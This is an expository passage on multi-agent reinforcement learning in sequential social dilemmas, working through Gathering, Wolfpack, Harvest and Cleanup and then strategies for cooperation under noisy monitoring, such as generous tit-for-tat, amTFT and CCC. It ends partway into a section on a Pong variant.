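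Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back and how long an agent stayed out of the game after being hit. They measured aggression as the rate at which an agent fired while both agents were in play. Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when a hit kept the rival out for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted.

A rough calculation shows how the two settings change the incentive. Suppose an agent collects $h_2$ apples per step while its rival is around and $h_1$ while it is alone. Hitting the rival takes $k$ steps, during which the agent collects nothing, and removes the rival for $N$ steps. Leaving discounting aside, an attack pays when

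$$N\,(h_1 - h_2) > k\,h_2.$$

If apples are so scarce that the agents compete for every one, $h_1$ is about twice $h_2$, and attacking is worthwhile whenever the rival is gone for longer than the attacker took to hit it. If apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are nearly equal, and attacking is not worthwhile however long the rival is gone. On this account, serious aggression needs both some scarcity and a long enough removal. Leibo and colleagues are not quite consistent, since they attribute high aggression to either condition alone in one place and to both together in another. They call the removal time "conflict cost", although a longer removal hurts only the victim and benefits the attacker.

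The peaceful policies came from settings with plentiful apples and short removals, and the aggressive ones from settings with scarce apples and long removals. Payoff matrices estimated from simulated play in every setting showed that some settings were not social dilemmas. Most of the others had the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The greed in these payoffs comes from the chance to remove a peaceful rival and take all the apples. The fear comes from facing an aggressive rival, because an agent then has to fire back to get any time alone with the apples.

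### Wolfpack and the value of a partner

In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves chasing a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance, called the capture radius, gets a reward. The reward is larger if both wolves are within it because, in the game's story, two wolves can protect the carcass from scavengers. The cooperative policy is to hunt together, and Leibo and colleagues measured cooperation as the average number of wolves per capture.

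That number rose as the team reward grew relative to the lone reward, and as the capture radius grew. In some runs, the wolves cooperated by meeting first and then going after the prey together. In others, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before closing in.

The team reward clearly affected the wolves by changing their incentives, but the effect of the radius is harder to interpret. A larger circle contains more wolves even if they move exactly as before, so some of the apparent increase in cooperation may come from how Leibo and colleagues counted it.

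"Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" (2017) extracted payoff matrices for Wolfpack the same way as for Gathering. The cooperative policies came from settings with a large radius and team bonus, and the defecting policies from settings where both were small. Depending on the setting, the resulting game was a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt or Chicken.

### Why larger networks had opposite effects

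Agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to which policy is harder to learn in each game. In Gathering, aggression is harder because an agent has to track a moving rival and line up its beam, while a peaceful agent can mostly ignore its rival and walk towards apples. Cooperation is harder in Wolfpack, since a pack hunter has to coordinate its movements with its partner's and a lone hunter can ignore its partner. Larger networks would produce this pattern if they made the harder policy easier to learn.

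This explanation fits the results. If it is right, two games with the same payoff matrix can lead learning agents to behave differently. The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because the two games had different payoffs. Wolfpack was each of the three kinds of dilemma under different settings, while Gathering was mostly a Prisoner's Dilemma when it was a dilemma.

Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, came closer to a controlled test by keeping the rewards fixed. Two agents on a five-by-five grid could catch a stag together for 25 each or pick a plant for 2. An agent that reached the stag alone lost 1. Hunting is therefore the better choice if the partner is more than about 12 per cent likely to join in. The agents saw the whole grid, and each learned independently with PPO, a widely used method that adjusts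 a policy directly to raise its reward.

Yasir and colleagues built eight versions of the game, varying whether the agents and the stag started in random places and whether the stag moved at random or walked towards the nearest agent. In five versions the agents mostly learned to hunt together. In the other three they settled for plants and together earned about 4 out of a possible 50.

They attribute the failures to the amount of randomness, which they call complexity, but their results only partly fit that explanation. One of the failures had a single random element, while two of the successes had two. The stag moved at random in all the failures, but also in one of the successes. A stag that walks up to the hunters is presumably easier to catch together, which would support the broader point of Leibo and colleagues that agents can miss a cooperative outcome with a far higher reward because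 the uncooperative policy is easier to find.

### Why more patient agents defected more

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a higher discount factor helps cooperation because it gives more weight to future retaliation. But Leibo and colleagues found that agents with a higher discount factor defected more readily in both games. The exception was Gathering with very plentiful apples, where even patient agents had no reason to attack.

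Their explanation for Gathering is that aggression is itself an investment. The agent gives up apples while it aims and collects its reward later, once the rival has gone. Suppose aiming takes 10 steps, the rival then disappears for 25, and its absence doubles the agent's harvest. Counted in units of the agent's normal harvest per step, the discounted cost and gain are:

| Discount factor | Cost of aiming | Gain from the rival's absence |
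|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 20.1 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 3.2 |

The patient agent attacks, while the impatient one keeps picking apples. Patience would help cooperation only if the agent also expected attacking now to bring punishment later and restraint to avoid it. These agents chose their actions from the current image alone, so they could not remember who had attacked whom.

This explanation doesn't apply to Wolfpack, where a lone capture brings an immediate reward and waiting for a partner takes time. Leibo and colleagues report that patience didn't favour hunting as a pack there, although one would expect it to, and they give no reason.

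Patience can have the opposite effect when cooperation brings the delayed reward. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), raising the discount factor at a fixed learning rate made Q-learners cooperate much more under a reputation system. A patient agent responds more strongly to delayed consequences, so the effect of patience on cooperation depends on whether those consequences favour cooperating in a particular game.

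Leibo and colleagues also varied the size of each network's replay buffer. Agents with a larger buffer defected less in both games. In Gathering, they suggest, more experience of the rival helps an agent dodge the beam more than it helps the agent aim. In Wolfpack, a larger buffer gives the wolves more chances to learn to coordinate.

### A resource that agents can destroy

Apples in Gathering always grow back, so the agents can fight over them but cannot use them up. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, removed that guarantee. A common-pool resource is one that is hard to fence off and that each user depletes for the others, such as a fishery or a shared pasture. In their commons game, which later researchers usually call Harvest, twelve agents collect apples whose regrowth depends on the apples still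 uneaten nearby. At every step, an empty apple site grows a new apple with this probability:

| Apples within a radius of 2 | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 |

Once the agents have eaten every apple in an area, nothing grows there until the game resets, which happens every 1,000 steps. The learning method, network and discount factor are the defaults from Gathering, but agents see slightly farther, 20 squares ahead. A single hit from the beam now removes an agent for 25 steps.

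Take an isolated patch of five apple sites in the shape of a plus sign, small enough for every site to lie within reach of the others. Suppose agents eat down to a certain number of apples and from then on take only the new ones. The harvest depends on where they stop:

| Apples left standing | Empty sites | Chance per site and step | New apples in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 50 |
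| 3 | 2 | 0.05 | 100 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.01 | 30 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.01 | 40 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving three apples is best. Eating one more cuts the yield by 70 per cent, and eating all of them ends it.

Suppose an agent finds three apples left. It can strip the patch for a reward of 3 almost at once, or leave the apples and share in the regrowth of 0.1 apples per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, that regrowth is worth about $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$, so an agent that has the patch to itself should leave the apples. If $n$ agents share the new apples equally, each share is worth $10/n$, so leaving the apples is better only with three agents or fewer. With twelve, a share is worth 0.83, and stripping the patch is clearly better. This assumes that all the others show restraint. If one of them is about to take the last apples anyway, waiting is worth even less.

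Perolat and colleagues trained a single agent alone on a small map where it could have destroyed its own supply of apples. It learned a nearly optimal policy that kept the apples growing. The learning method can therefore handle the delayed harm from overharvesting when one agent bears all of it.

### Four measures of a group's outcome

In a group, an agent's own reward shows little about the state of the commons. Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures, in which $N$ is the number of agents, $T$ the number of steps in an episode and $R^i$ the total reward of agent $i$:

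- Efficiency, $U = \mathbb{E}\big[\sum_i R^i / T\big]$, is the reward that the whole group collects per step.
- Equality, $E = 1 - \dfrac{\sum_i \sum_j |R^i - R^j|}{2N \sum_i R^i}$, is 1 when all agents get the same. If one agent out of twelve takes everything, it is $1/12$.
- Sustainability, $S = \mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i t^i\big]$, is the average step at which agents collect their rewards, with $t^i$ the average for agent $i$. Steady harvesting over 1,000 steps gives about 500. If the apples run out at step 200, it cannot exceed 200.
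- Peace, $P = \mathbb{E}\big[NT - \sum_i \sum_t I^i_t\big]/T$, is the average number of agents in play, where $I^i_t$ is 1 if agent $i$ is in time-out at step $t$ and 0 otherwise.

Sustainability measures only when agents eat, so a group that eats very little still scores well if it spreads its eating over time. The measure should be read alongside efficiency.

### Naivety, tragedy and maturity

On a large open map, the twelve agents went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naivety, tragedy and maturity.

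The naivety phase lasted for about the first 900 episodes. At first the agents wandered at random and ate any apples they found. Plenty of apples remained, and the group's harvest was near its peak. The agents gradually learned to head for dense patches. They found no use for the beam and mostly stopped firing it, so peace rose.

In the tragedy phase that followed, the agents became so good at harvesting that the apples had no time to recover, and sustainability fell sharply. At the worst point, they collected fewer than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random. In a typical episode from this phase, they had taken the last apple by about step 500.

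The maturity phase began at about episode 1,500. Where apples were very scarce, agents learned that hitting a rival, which put it in time-out, left more apples for themselves. They then began doing this when apples were less and less scarce, and peace declined steadily. Efficiency and sustainability recovered and ended slightly above their original levels, because with more agents in time-out at any moment, fewer were eating and the apples had time to grow back.

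The first part of this history is better described as an absence of cooperation than as its collapse. The early agents spared apples only because they were bad at finding them, and nothing in their policies made them hold back once they improved. The recovery doesn't show restraint either, because sustainability in this game comes from excluding competitors, as Wu (2026) notes in *Gossip Agents*.

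Firing the beam was the defection in Gathering, but in the commons game it reduced overharvesting, which was the defection there. Overharvesting was worst among agents that hardly ever fired. The number of attacks is therefore a poor measure of cooperation unless one knows how the resource responds to harvesting.

A control run supports the claim that time-outs caused the recovery. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the time-out beam, sustainability ended considerably lower, and agents often used up their apples before the end of the episode.

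### Territory and inequality

If exclusion protects the apples, an agent that can exclude everyone else should preserve its patch. Perolat and colleagues tested this by giving the beam to only one of the twelve agents. It learned to drive the others out of a small territory and harvest there sustainably. It collected more apples than the rest while moving over a smaller part of the map. The other eleven stripped most of what remained. The armed agent's territory was like the plus-shaped patch with $n = 1$, where an agent benefits from restraint. Perolat and colleagues point out that people have also divided resources this way in lobster fisheries and laboratory games.

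The researchers then gave all twelve agents the beam again and varied the walls. Where each region had a single entrance, an agent could guard it easily, and outcomes became much less equal. The first agent to learn how to hold a region took most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up if all regions were equally productive, but never did if one region was richer. On maps with several entrances or no walls, learning first gave an agent no lasting advantage.

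So when exclusion is easy, the recovery leaves rewards less evenly shared. Fighting also solves the first dilemma but creates a second, because agents fight more than is best for the group. After 3,000 episodes, Perolat and colleagues plotted a Schelling diagram comparing a policy that uses the beam with one that doesn't. An agent earned more by using the beam, however many of the others used it. The group as a whole did best when five agents used it and seven didn't, but self-interest leads all twelve to use it.

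### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues reused the commons game under the name Harvest and added a second game, Cleanup, in which agents are tempted to leave work to others. They tested whether agents that dislike unequal rewards would cooperate better than a baseline of ordinary learners. Each game has five agents, which each see a 15-by-15 window and learn with A3C, a method that, like PPO, adjusts a policy directly.

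In Cleanup, apples worth 1 grow in a field, and a separate river supplies them with water. Waste builds up in the river, and the more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow. At each step new waste appears with probability 0.5 until it covers 40 per cent of the river, and at that level no apples grow at all. Every episode starts there. Agents can remove waste with a cleaning beam, which pays nothing and takes them away from the apples. (Hughes and colleagues' appendix prints a formula in which more waste means more apples. This contradicts their description of the game and is presumably a slip.)

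The group has to clean about 500 times in an episode of 1,000 steps just to keep the level of waste steady. Cleaning produces apples for the agents standing in the field, and if no agent cleans, none of them gets any apples.

In Harvest, regrowth still depends on apple density, but the probabilities are somewhat different: 0.005 with one apple nearby, 0.02 with two, and 0.05 with three or more. For the plus-shaped patch, leaving three apples is still best and still yields 0.1 per step. With five agents and a discount factor of 0.99, each agent's share of that yield is worth 2. Stripping the patch yields 3, so agents still have an incentive to do it even though there are fewer of them.

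The beam changed more. In both games it now subtracts 50 from the target's reward and 1 from the shooter's, and the target stays in play. This penalty can deter overharvesting, but it doesn't reduce the number of agents eating, the way Perolat and colleagues' agents preserved their commons. It also doesn't leave the shooter alone with the apples, so an ordinary learner has much less reason to learn to use the beam.

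The ordinary learners failed in both games. Their failure in Harvest probably corresponds to the tragedy phase, without the time-outs that had let agents escape it. But Hughes and colleagues also changed the number of agents and the learning method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the beam's effect.

Cleanup also poses a problem for exploration. An agent that cleans at random gets no immediate reward, and any apples that result appear later and elsewhere, perhaps in front of another agent. An agent that has never seen a clean river has no experience from which to learn the value of cleaning.

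Hughes and colleagues needed cooperators to confirm that these games were social dilemmas, but ordinary training did not produce them. In Harvest, they created cooperators by preventing some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they made some agents defectors by taking away their cleaning beam and gave the others a small reward for the group's success. The resulting Schelling diagrams showed that both games met the conditions for a social dilemma. In Cleanup, the problem is greed, since an agent does better by not cleaning when the other four cooperate. Human players face the same pattern of incentives, according to *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025).

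### What later versions changed

Researchers still use all these games except Wolfpack as test beds, often with altered rules. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses a version of Cleanup in which an agent loses 1 reward for using the cleaning beam. The penalty beam lowers the target's reward and removes the target for 25 steps. An agent that cleans therefore loses reward directly as well as time, which makes the dilemma harsher than in the original. The paper keeps Gathering close to the 2017 rules but fixes apple regrowth time and removal time at 25 steps each, so it does not vary the two settings that drove the original result.

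A later study also found that ordinary learners fail in these games. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt both games to run on graphics processors and trained independent PPO agents with an 11-by-11 view. When each agent received only its own reward, the average return was 0 in Clean Up and 67 in an open version of Harvest. When all agents received the group's reward, the averages were 970 and 420. The same learners did far better with the same view, which suggests that incentives are at least part of the problem.

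The two games also differ in their Schelling diagrams. In Clean Up, the motive to defect is greed. Apples grow only if at least three agents clean, so an agent that cleans alone achieves nothing. In Open Harvest, the motive is fear. An agent does better by cooperating if everyone else does, but a single defector ruins the outcome for the others by taking the last apples in each patch.

That seems to conflict with the calculation for the plus-shaped patch, where stripping was the better choice even if all the others held back. The results differ because that calculation discounted future reward, while a Schelling diagram of this kind counts all the reward in an episode equally. Without discounting, one of five agents that share 100 new apples gets 20 by waiting and 3 by stripping. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 values the same 20 apples at only 2, because most of them are hundreds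 of steps away. So a game that is a Stag Hunt by its final scores can be closer to a Prisoner's Dilemma for the agents that learn it.

Patience should help here, unlike in Gathering. At a discount factor of 0.999, even one of twelve agents would value its share of the patch at about 5 over a full episode, and it would gain from holding back if it could rely on the others to do the same.

The recovery through time-outs has replicated less well. Wu trained ten independent deep Q-learners on Harvest with a time-out beam, as the baseline for a study of reputation. The average harvest peaked at about 67 apples per agent early in training, then fell to about 50, and sustainability fell from roughly 480 to 260. Wu reports no recovery, although training continued past 5,000 episodes and the 2017 agents had begun to recover after about 1,500. The agents had discovered the beam, since they spent more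 time in time-out than those in any of Wu's reputation conditions.

| Version of Harvest | Agents | View | Effect of the beam | Ordinary learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | 12 | 20 squares ahead, 10 to each side | Removes target for 25 steps | Depletion, then recovery |
| Hughes and colleagues | 5 | 15 × 15 | Fines target 50, costs shooter 1 | No good outcome |
| Wu | 10 | 11 × 11 | Removes target for a time | Depletion, no reported recovery |
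| Mohamed and colleagues | 7 | Whole map | Fines target 50, costs shooter 1 | Low harvest, eaten early |

Wu's result suggests that fighting over a commons doesn't reliably prevent its overuse. The outcome may depend on whether time-outs keep enough agents away from the same patch for long enough, which depends on the map, the number of agents and how far they can see. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them made the difference.

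In Mohamed and colleagues' versions of the games, ordinary PPO agents rarely cleaned the river, and they stripped the orchard, even when they could see the whole map. In Harvest, the best of the agents that estimated how well the others were doing collected twice as much and ate their apples four times later on average. In *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), every team of language models also eventually exhausted a version of Harvest with hidden rules.

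## What happens when an agent cannot see what its partner did?

An agent in Harvest can only punish overharvesting that it sees, and other agents often eat outside its view. Tit-for-tat works well between players who see every move, so it is a good strategy for testing what happens when they sometimes misread one.

### One misread move

Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma and have cooperated so far. In one round, A mistakes B's cooperation for defection, so A defects in the next round. B sees this correctly and defects in the round after that, just as A returns to cooperation. From then on they take turns exploiting each other, and each averages 2 a round instead of 3. This continues until one of them misreads another move, which is equally likely to lead to mutual defection or restore cooperation.

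To find the long-run result, let each player misread its partner's last move with probability $\eta$, independently of the other. If B cooperates in round $t$ with probability $y_t$, A cooperates in the next round with probability

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,y_t + \eta\,(1-y_t) = \tfrac12 + (1-2\eta)\big(y_t - \tfrac12\big).$$

The same holds with A and B swapped. Each round therefore multiplies the difference between the probability of cooperation and one half by $1-2\eta$, so players who start out cooperating still cooperate with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-2\eta)^t$ after $t$ rounds. This probability tends to one half for any error rate between 0 and 1, however small.

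The two players' moves in the same round are also independent. A's move depends on B's previous move, which depends on A's move before that, while B's move depends on the other half of the history. Since each player cooperates half the time, the four joint outcomes become equally common, and each player earns $(3+0+4+1)/4 = 2$ on average.

A lower error rate only delays the breakdown of cooperation between two tit-for-tat players. Their probability of cooperating falls to 75 per cent after about 34 rounds if they misread 1 per cent of moves, and after about 346 rounds if they misread 0.1 per cent. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) likewise found that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically even when noise is arbitrarily low. According to *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas*, two tit-for-tat players end up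 earning as little as two players who choose at random.

GRIM does worse because, in its original form, a single misreading ends cooperation for good. But *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* points out that noise can also break up mutual defection and give cooperative strategies another chance.

### Forgiveness and its price

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after apparent cooperation, and after an apparent defection it still cooperates with probability $q$. Two such players cooperate in a share

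$$x = \frac{q + (1-q)\,\eta}{1-(1-q)(1-2\eta)}$$

of rounds in the long run. With a 1 per cent error rate, the results are:

| Apparent defections forgiven, $q$ | Cooperation between two such players | Payoff to each | Payoff to a constant defector | Payoff to its generous partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2.00 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| One in ten | 92.4% | 2.85 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| One third | 98.1% | 2.96 | 2.02 | 0.66 |
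| Two thirds | 99.5% | 2.99 | 3.01 | 0.33 |
| All | 100% | 3.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

A little forgiveness restores most of the lost cooperation. Raising the chance of forgiving a defection from one third to two thirds adds very little cooperation, but it increases a constant defector's payoff from about 2 to about 3. At two thirds, defecting against a generous player earns a slightly higher payoff than the 2.99 from cooperating with one.

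The highest safe level follows from what a partner gains by cooperating. Cooperation costs the partner 1 now and raises the chance that the generous player cooperates next time by $(1-2\eta)(1-q)$, which is worth 3 times that amount one round later. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting if

$$3\gamma\,(1-2\eta)(1-q) \ge 1.$$

This condition becomes the familiar threshold $\gamma \ge 1/3$ when there are no errors and no forgiveness. For very patient players and a 1 per cent error rate, the condition limits $q$ to just under 0.66. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* gives the same limit for games in which players take turns. Even tit-for-tat with no forgiveness cannot make cooperation worthwhile if players misread more than a third of moves.

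Molander concluded that some generosity can restore cooperation without the risk of exploitation. That is right if it means that a partner has no reason to defect. But an agent whose partner always defects still loses by being generous, and forgiving two thirds of the defections cuts its payoff from 0.99 to 0.33 a round. An agent with many partners may also have to be stricter. In *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, a player's experience with one partner can affect how it treats another, and the maximum generosity at which cooperators could resist a lone defector fell as players had more neighbours.

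Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, list two other remedies for errors in carrying out a move. One is win-stay, lose-shift, which recovers from a misreading as it does from an exploratory defection, but cooperates every other round against a constant defector. The other is contrition, in which a player who defected by accident accepts the retaliation without retaliating in turn. Contrition depends on knowing who made the mistake. If A misreads B's cooperation as defection and defects in response, A believes its defection was justified and B believes it was unprovoked, so neither sees a reason to be contrite.

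### When everyone sees the same evidence

Two tit-for-tat players retaliate at different times because only one of them sees the apparent defection. If both saw it, they could start and stop retaliating together. Economists use the term public monitoring for settings where all players observe the same signal, even if it doesn't reliably show what anyone did.

Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma hear an alarm that sounds in 1 per cent of rounds when both cooperate and in 11 per cent when one defects. After an alarm, they both defect for a fixed number of rounds and then resume cooperation. For very patient players, the punishment must last at least six rounds to make defection unprofitable. With six rounds, they spend about 6 per cent of their time punishing and average 2.89 each. Even though the alarm misses most defections, they do far better than with tit-for-tat and private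 misreadings.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyses a cartel in which each firm knows its own output and the market price but not its rivals' output. The price may fall because a rival has overproduced or because demand is weak. The firms restrict output until the price drops below an agreed trigger, then compete for a fixed period, then restrict output again. A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes a price war more likely, and in equilibrium the two effects balance.

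In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, so weak demand triggers every price war. The firms know this but punish anyway, because if they stopped, they could all overproduce without risk and none would have reason to hold back. Punishing innocent firms is therefore part of how cooperation works when evidence is imperfect, and a period of mutual defection need not mean that cooperation has broken down. Green and Porter give an example with weekly prices in which a normal week has a 2.5 per cent chance of triggering a price war and each war lasts ten weeks. Those numbers are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. At those values, the cartel would spend a fifth of its time in price wars.

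### When each agent sees only its own evidence

Learning agents usually have private monitoring, meaning each gets its own signal about the others. *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors* (2021) describes this for the Prisoner's Dilemma using two probabilities, one that only a particular player misreads the other's move and one that both players misread at once. How much the errors coincide matters a great deal.

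Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, uses a two-round example to show why cooperation can fail when players don't see each other's moves directly. They first play a Prisoner's Dilemma, then a coordination game with a good and a bad outcome. The second game stands for the rest of a longer relationship. If both players see every move, they can cooperate in the first round by threatening to settle for the bad outcome after any defection. Nearly the same holds if they instead see signals of the moves that are accurate and almost always agree. But if errors in the two players' signals are independent, both defect in the first round of any equilibrium where each player has a single best action. This holds for any error rate above zero.

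Suppose the equilibrium calls for both agents to cooperate, and A receives a signal that B defected. A is certain that B cooperated, because B's strategy requires it, so A attributes the signal to error. Because errors are independent, A also learns nothing about what B saw, and therefore nothing about what B will do next. A has no reason to change its behaviour. But if A ignores the signal, B can defect without consequences.

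Economists have found ways around this. In one approach, players randomise, so that a bad signal is real evidence that the partner defected. Wolitzky describes these constructions as delicate and hard to generalise. In a second approach, each player retaliates just often enough to make its partner indifferent between cooperating and defecting after any history. A player's best action then doesn't depend on its beliefs about the past, so economists call the result a belief-free equilibrium. Generous tit-for-tat becomes one when $q$ exactly equals the limit calculated above.

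Such an equilibrium looks fragile for agents that learn. Wolitzky notes that an indifferent player has no reason to base its move on an uninformative signal, and should instead follow any slight preference it has for one action. A learner has the same difficulty, because the gradient with respect to its own cooperation is zero, so any noise in its estimates can push it either way. If its partner forgives less than the limit, cooperation becomes strictly better, but the learner then stops retaliating, as it would against tit-for-tat.

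Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derived a limit that holds for both public and private monitoring. In any equilibrium,

$$\text{gain from defecting} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\times\;\chi^2\;\times\;\text{variance of payoffs}}.$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how much a defection changes the probabilities of the signals. For a player whose partner misreads its moves at rate $\eta$, it is $(1-2\eta)^2/\big(\eta(1-\eta)\big)$ when the player is supposed to cooperate. That comes to 97 at a 1 per cent error rate, 7.1 at 10 per cent and 0.17 at 40 per cent. Patience can make up for poor evidence, but players need much more of it. With the same variance of payoffs, the limit is about the same for players who misread 10 per cent of moves and have $\gamma = 0.992$ as for players who misread 1 per cent and have $\gamma = 0.9$.

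### Judging a partner's actions by their expected effects

The resource games are difficult even when no signal goes wrong, because no single action is labelled as cooperation. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) built a version of tit-for-tat for such games, called approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). It measures a defection by how much the partner can expect to gain from it.

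The agent first learns two pairs of policies by playing against a copy of itself. In one round of training each copy receives only its own reward, which produces the defecting policies $\pi^D$. In the other each receives the sum of both rewards, which produces the cooperative policies $\pi^C$. During play the agent, as player 1, starts with $\pi^C_1$. Whenever its partner takes an action $a_2$ in state $s$, the agent calculates a debit,

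$$d = Q^2_{CC}\big(s, \pi^C_1(s), a_2\big) - Q^2_{CC}\big(s, \pi^C_1(s), \pi^C_2(s)\big),$$

where $Q^2_{CC}$ is the partner's expected total reward if both players cooperate from the next step on. The debit is therefore what the partner gains by choosing $a_2$ instead of the cooperative action. To estimate it, the agent simulates many copies of the game from the current state, half starting with each action, and compares the partner's average rewards.

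The agent adds up the debits. When the total passes a threshold, it switches to $\pi^D_1$ for $k$ steps, with $k$ long enough that the partner loses more than $\alpha$ times what it gained, for some $\alpha$ above 1. Then it clears the total and returns to cooperation whatever the partner did in the meantime. (Lerer and Peysakhovich print the two terms of the partner's loss in reverse order, which would make the loss negative.)

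They proved that, without noise or estimation error, a partner that knows everything does best by cooperating as long as the agent does. The result requires the partner's long-run loss from mutual defection to exceed $d^*/\gamma$ in every state, where $d^*$ is the largest possible debit. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, $d^*$ is 1 and the loss is $2/(1-\gamma)$, so the condition is again $\gamma > 1/3$.

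One test used Coins, a game on a five-by-five grid in which an agent gets 1 point for picking up any coin, and its partner loses 2 if the coin was the partner's colour. Two pure cooperators averaged 68 points each, two defectors averaged 2, and two amTFT agents averaged 63. A partner scored 33 points more by cooperating with an amTFT agent than by defecting against it, but 41 points more by defecting against a pure cooperator than by cooperating with it.

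Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried a GRIM agent, which switched to permanent defection when its partner deviated from the action its own cooperative policy would have chosen. Two GRIM agents averaged 2, the same as two defectors. Agents can cooperate equally well by taking different routes to the same coin, but GRIM treats every difference as defection. So misreadings can end cooperation even when both agents see every action perfectly. Under amTFT, a harmless difference produces a debit of about zero.

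However, the debit measures the partner's gain, not the agent's loss. A partner that harms the agent without gaining from it adds nothing to the debit, so amTFT gives no protection against pure sabotage.

When Lerer and Peysakhovich paired a fixed amTFT agent with a new selfish learner in Coins, the learner came to cooperate, whereas learners paired with a pure cooperator learned to exploit it. This agrees with what Sandholm and Crites found for Q-learners facing tit-for-tat. But amTFT has to see the state and its partner's actions, know the partner's rewards during training, and be able to simulate the game. If the partner acts out of sight, amTFT has no action to evaluate.

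### Judging a partner by one's own rewards

In a second paper, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, proposed an agent that never looks at its partner's actions. Their agent follows consequentialist conditional cooperation, or CCC. It cooperates while its own average reward so far is above a threshold,

$$T = (1-\alpha)\,\rho_{CC} + \alpha\,\rho_{CD}, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1,$$

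and otherwise plays its defecting policy. Here $\rho_{CC}$ is the average reward it would get in the long run if both cooperated, $\rho_{CD}$ is what it would get by cooperating with a defector, and $\alpha$ sets how lenient it is (a different quantity from amTFT's $\alpha$).

The method assumes that the game is reward-ergodic, meaning that for any pair of policies, each player's average reward settles at a value that does not depend on the game's starting state. Without this assumption, a low reward might result from a bad start. Harvest violates this assumption because stripped patches stay bare however well the agents behave afterwards.

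Peysakhovich and Lerer proved two long-run results, assuming ergodicity and some conditions on the two policies. If the partner always cooperates, both players' average rewards approach the cooperative rates, so mistaking cooperation for defection has no lasting effect on those averages. If the partner's policy drives the agent's average reward permanently below the threshold $T$, the partner gets no more than it would from mutual defection, because the agent then always defects and the partner can do no better than defect too.

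The second result still allows a partner to gain by defecting in a small share of rounds. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, $\rho_{CC} = 3$ and $\rho_{CD} = 0$, so $\alpha = 0.1$ gives a threshold of 2.7. A partner that defects in slightly less than a tenth of rounds keeps the agent's average payoff above 2.7 and averages almost 3.1 itself, more than the 3 it would get from full cooperation. The partner could also cooperate for 900 rounds and then defect about 100 times in a row before the agent's average fell to 2.7.

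Averages take time to settle, so in practice the threshold changes as the game goes on:

1. At every step the agent advances two sets of simulated games, one between two cooperators and one between a cooperator and a defector.
2. It finds the total reward so far that marks a low percentile of the cooperators' games, and the average total for a cooperator facing a defector.
3. It weights these by $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$ to get the current threshold.
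4. It cooperates if its own total reward is at or above that threshold and defects if it is not.

### Fishery

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested CCC on Fishery, a game in which the partner's actions are hidden. Two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see across it. Each side is a five-by-five grid. Young fish appear on one side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 and a mature one 3, so an agent that spares a young fish gives up 1 and offers its partner 3, the same amounts as in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent can tell that its partner is cooperating only from the mature fish that keep arriving.

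They trained 50 pairs of agents under each reward scheme. The selfish agents caught everything, while those rewarded for the joint catch learned to leave young fish alone. CCC agents built from these policies, using the 10th percentile and $\alpha = 0.05$, kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from exploiting them fully. The CCC agents also did well with one another in 1,000-step games, even though the agents in the tournament had never trained together. An agent can therefore cooperate conditionally without seeing any of its partner's actions, if those actions affect its own rewards soon enough.

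The hidden half of the lake did cause trouble in training. Learning methods that estimate the value of each observation failed to produce cooperators, but a method that adjusts the policy without such estimates worked. Peysakhovich and Lerer suspect that the first methods failed because an agent sees much the same thing after eating a young fish as after letting it swim away, although the two situations differ greatly in value to the pair.

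During play, a CCC agent needs only its own rewards, but training its cooperative policy requires both players' rewards. Setting the threshold requires a simulator of the game and a fair idea of how cooperators and defectors behave.

### Pong with certain and uncertain losses

To compare CCC with amTFT, Peysakhovich and Lerer used a version of Pong in which a player that scores gets 1 and its opponent loses 2. Cooperators hit the ball gently back and forth so that nobody scores. In a riskier version, the opponent loses 20 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses nothing, so the average loss is still 2.

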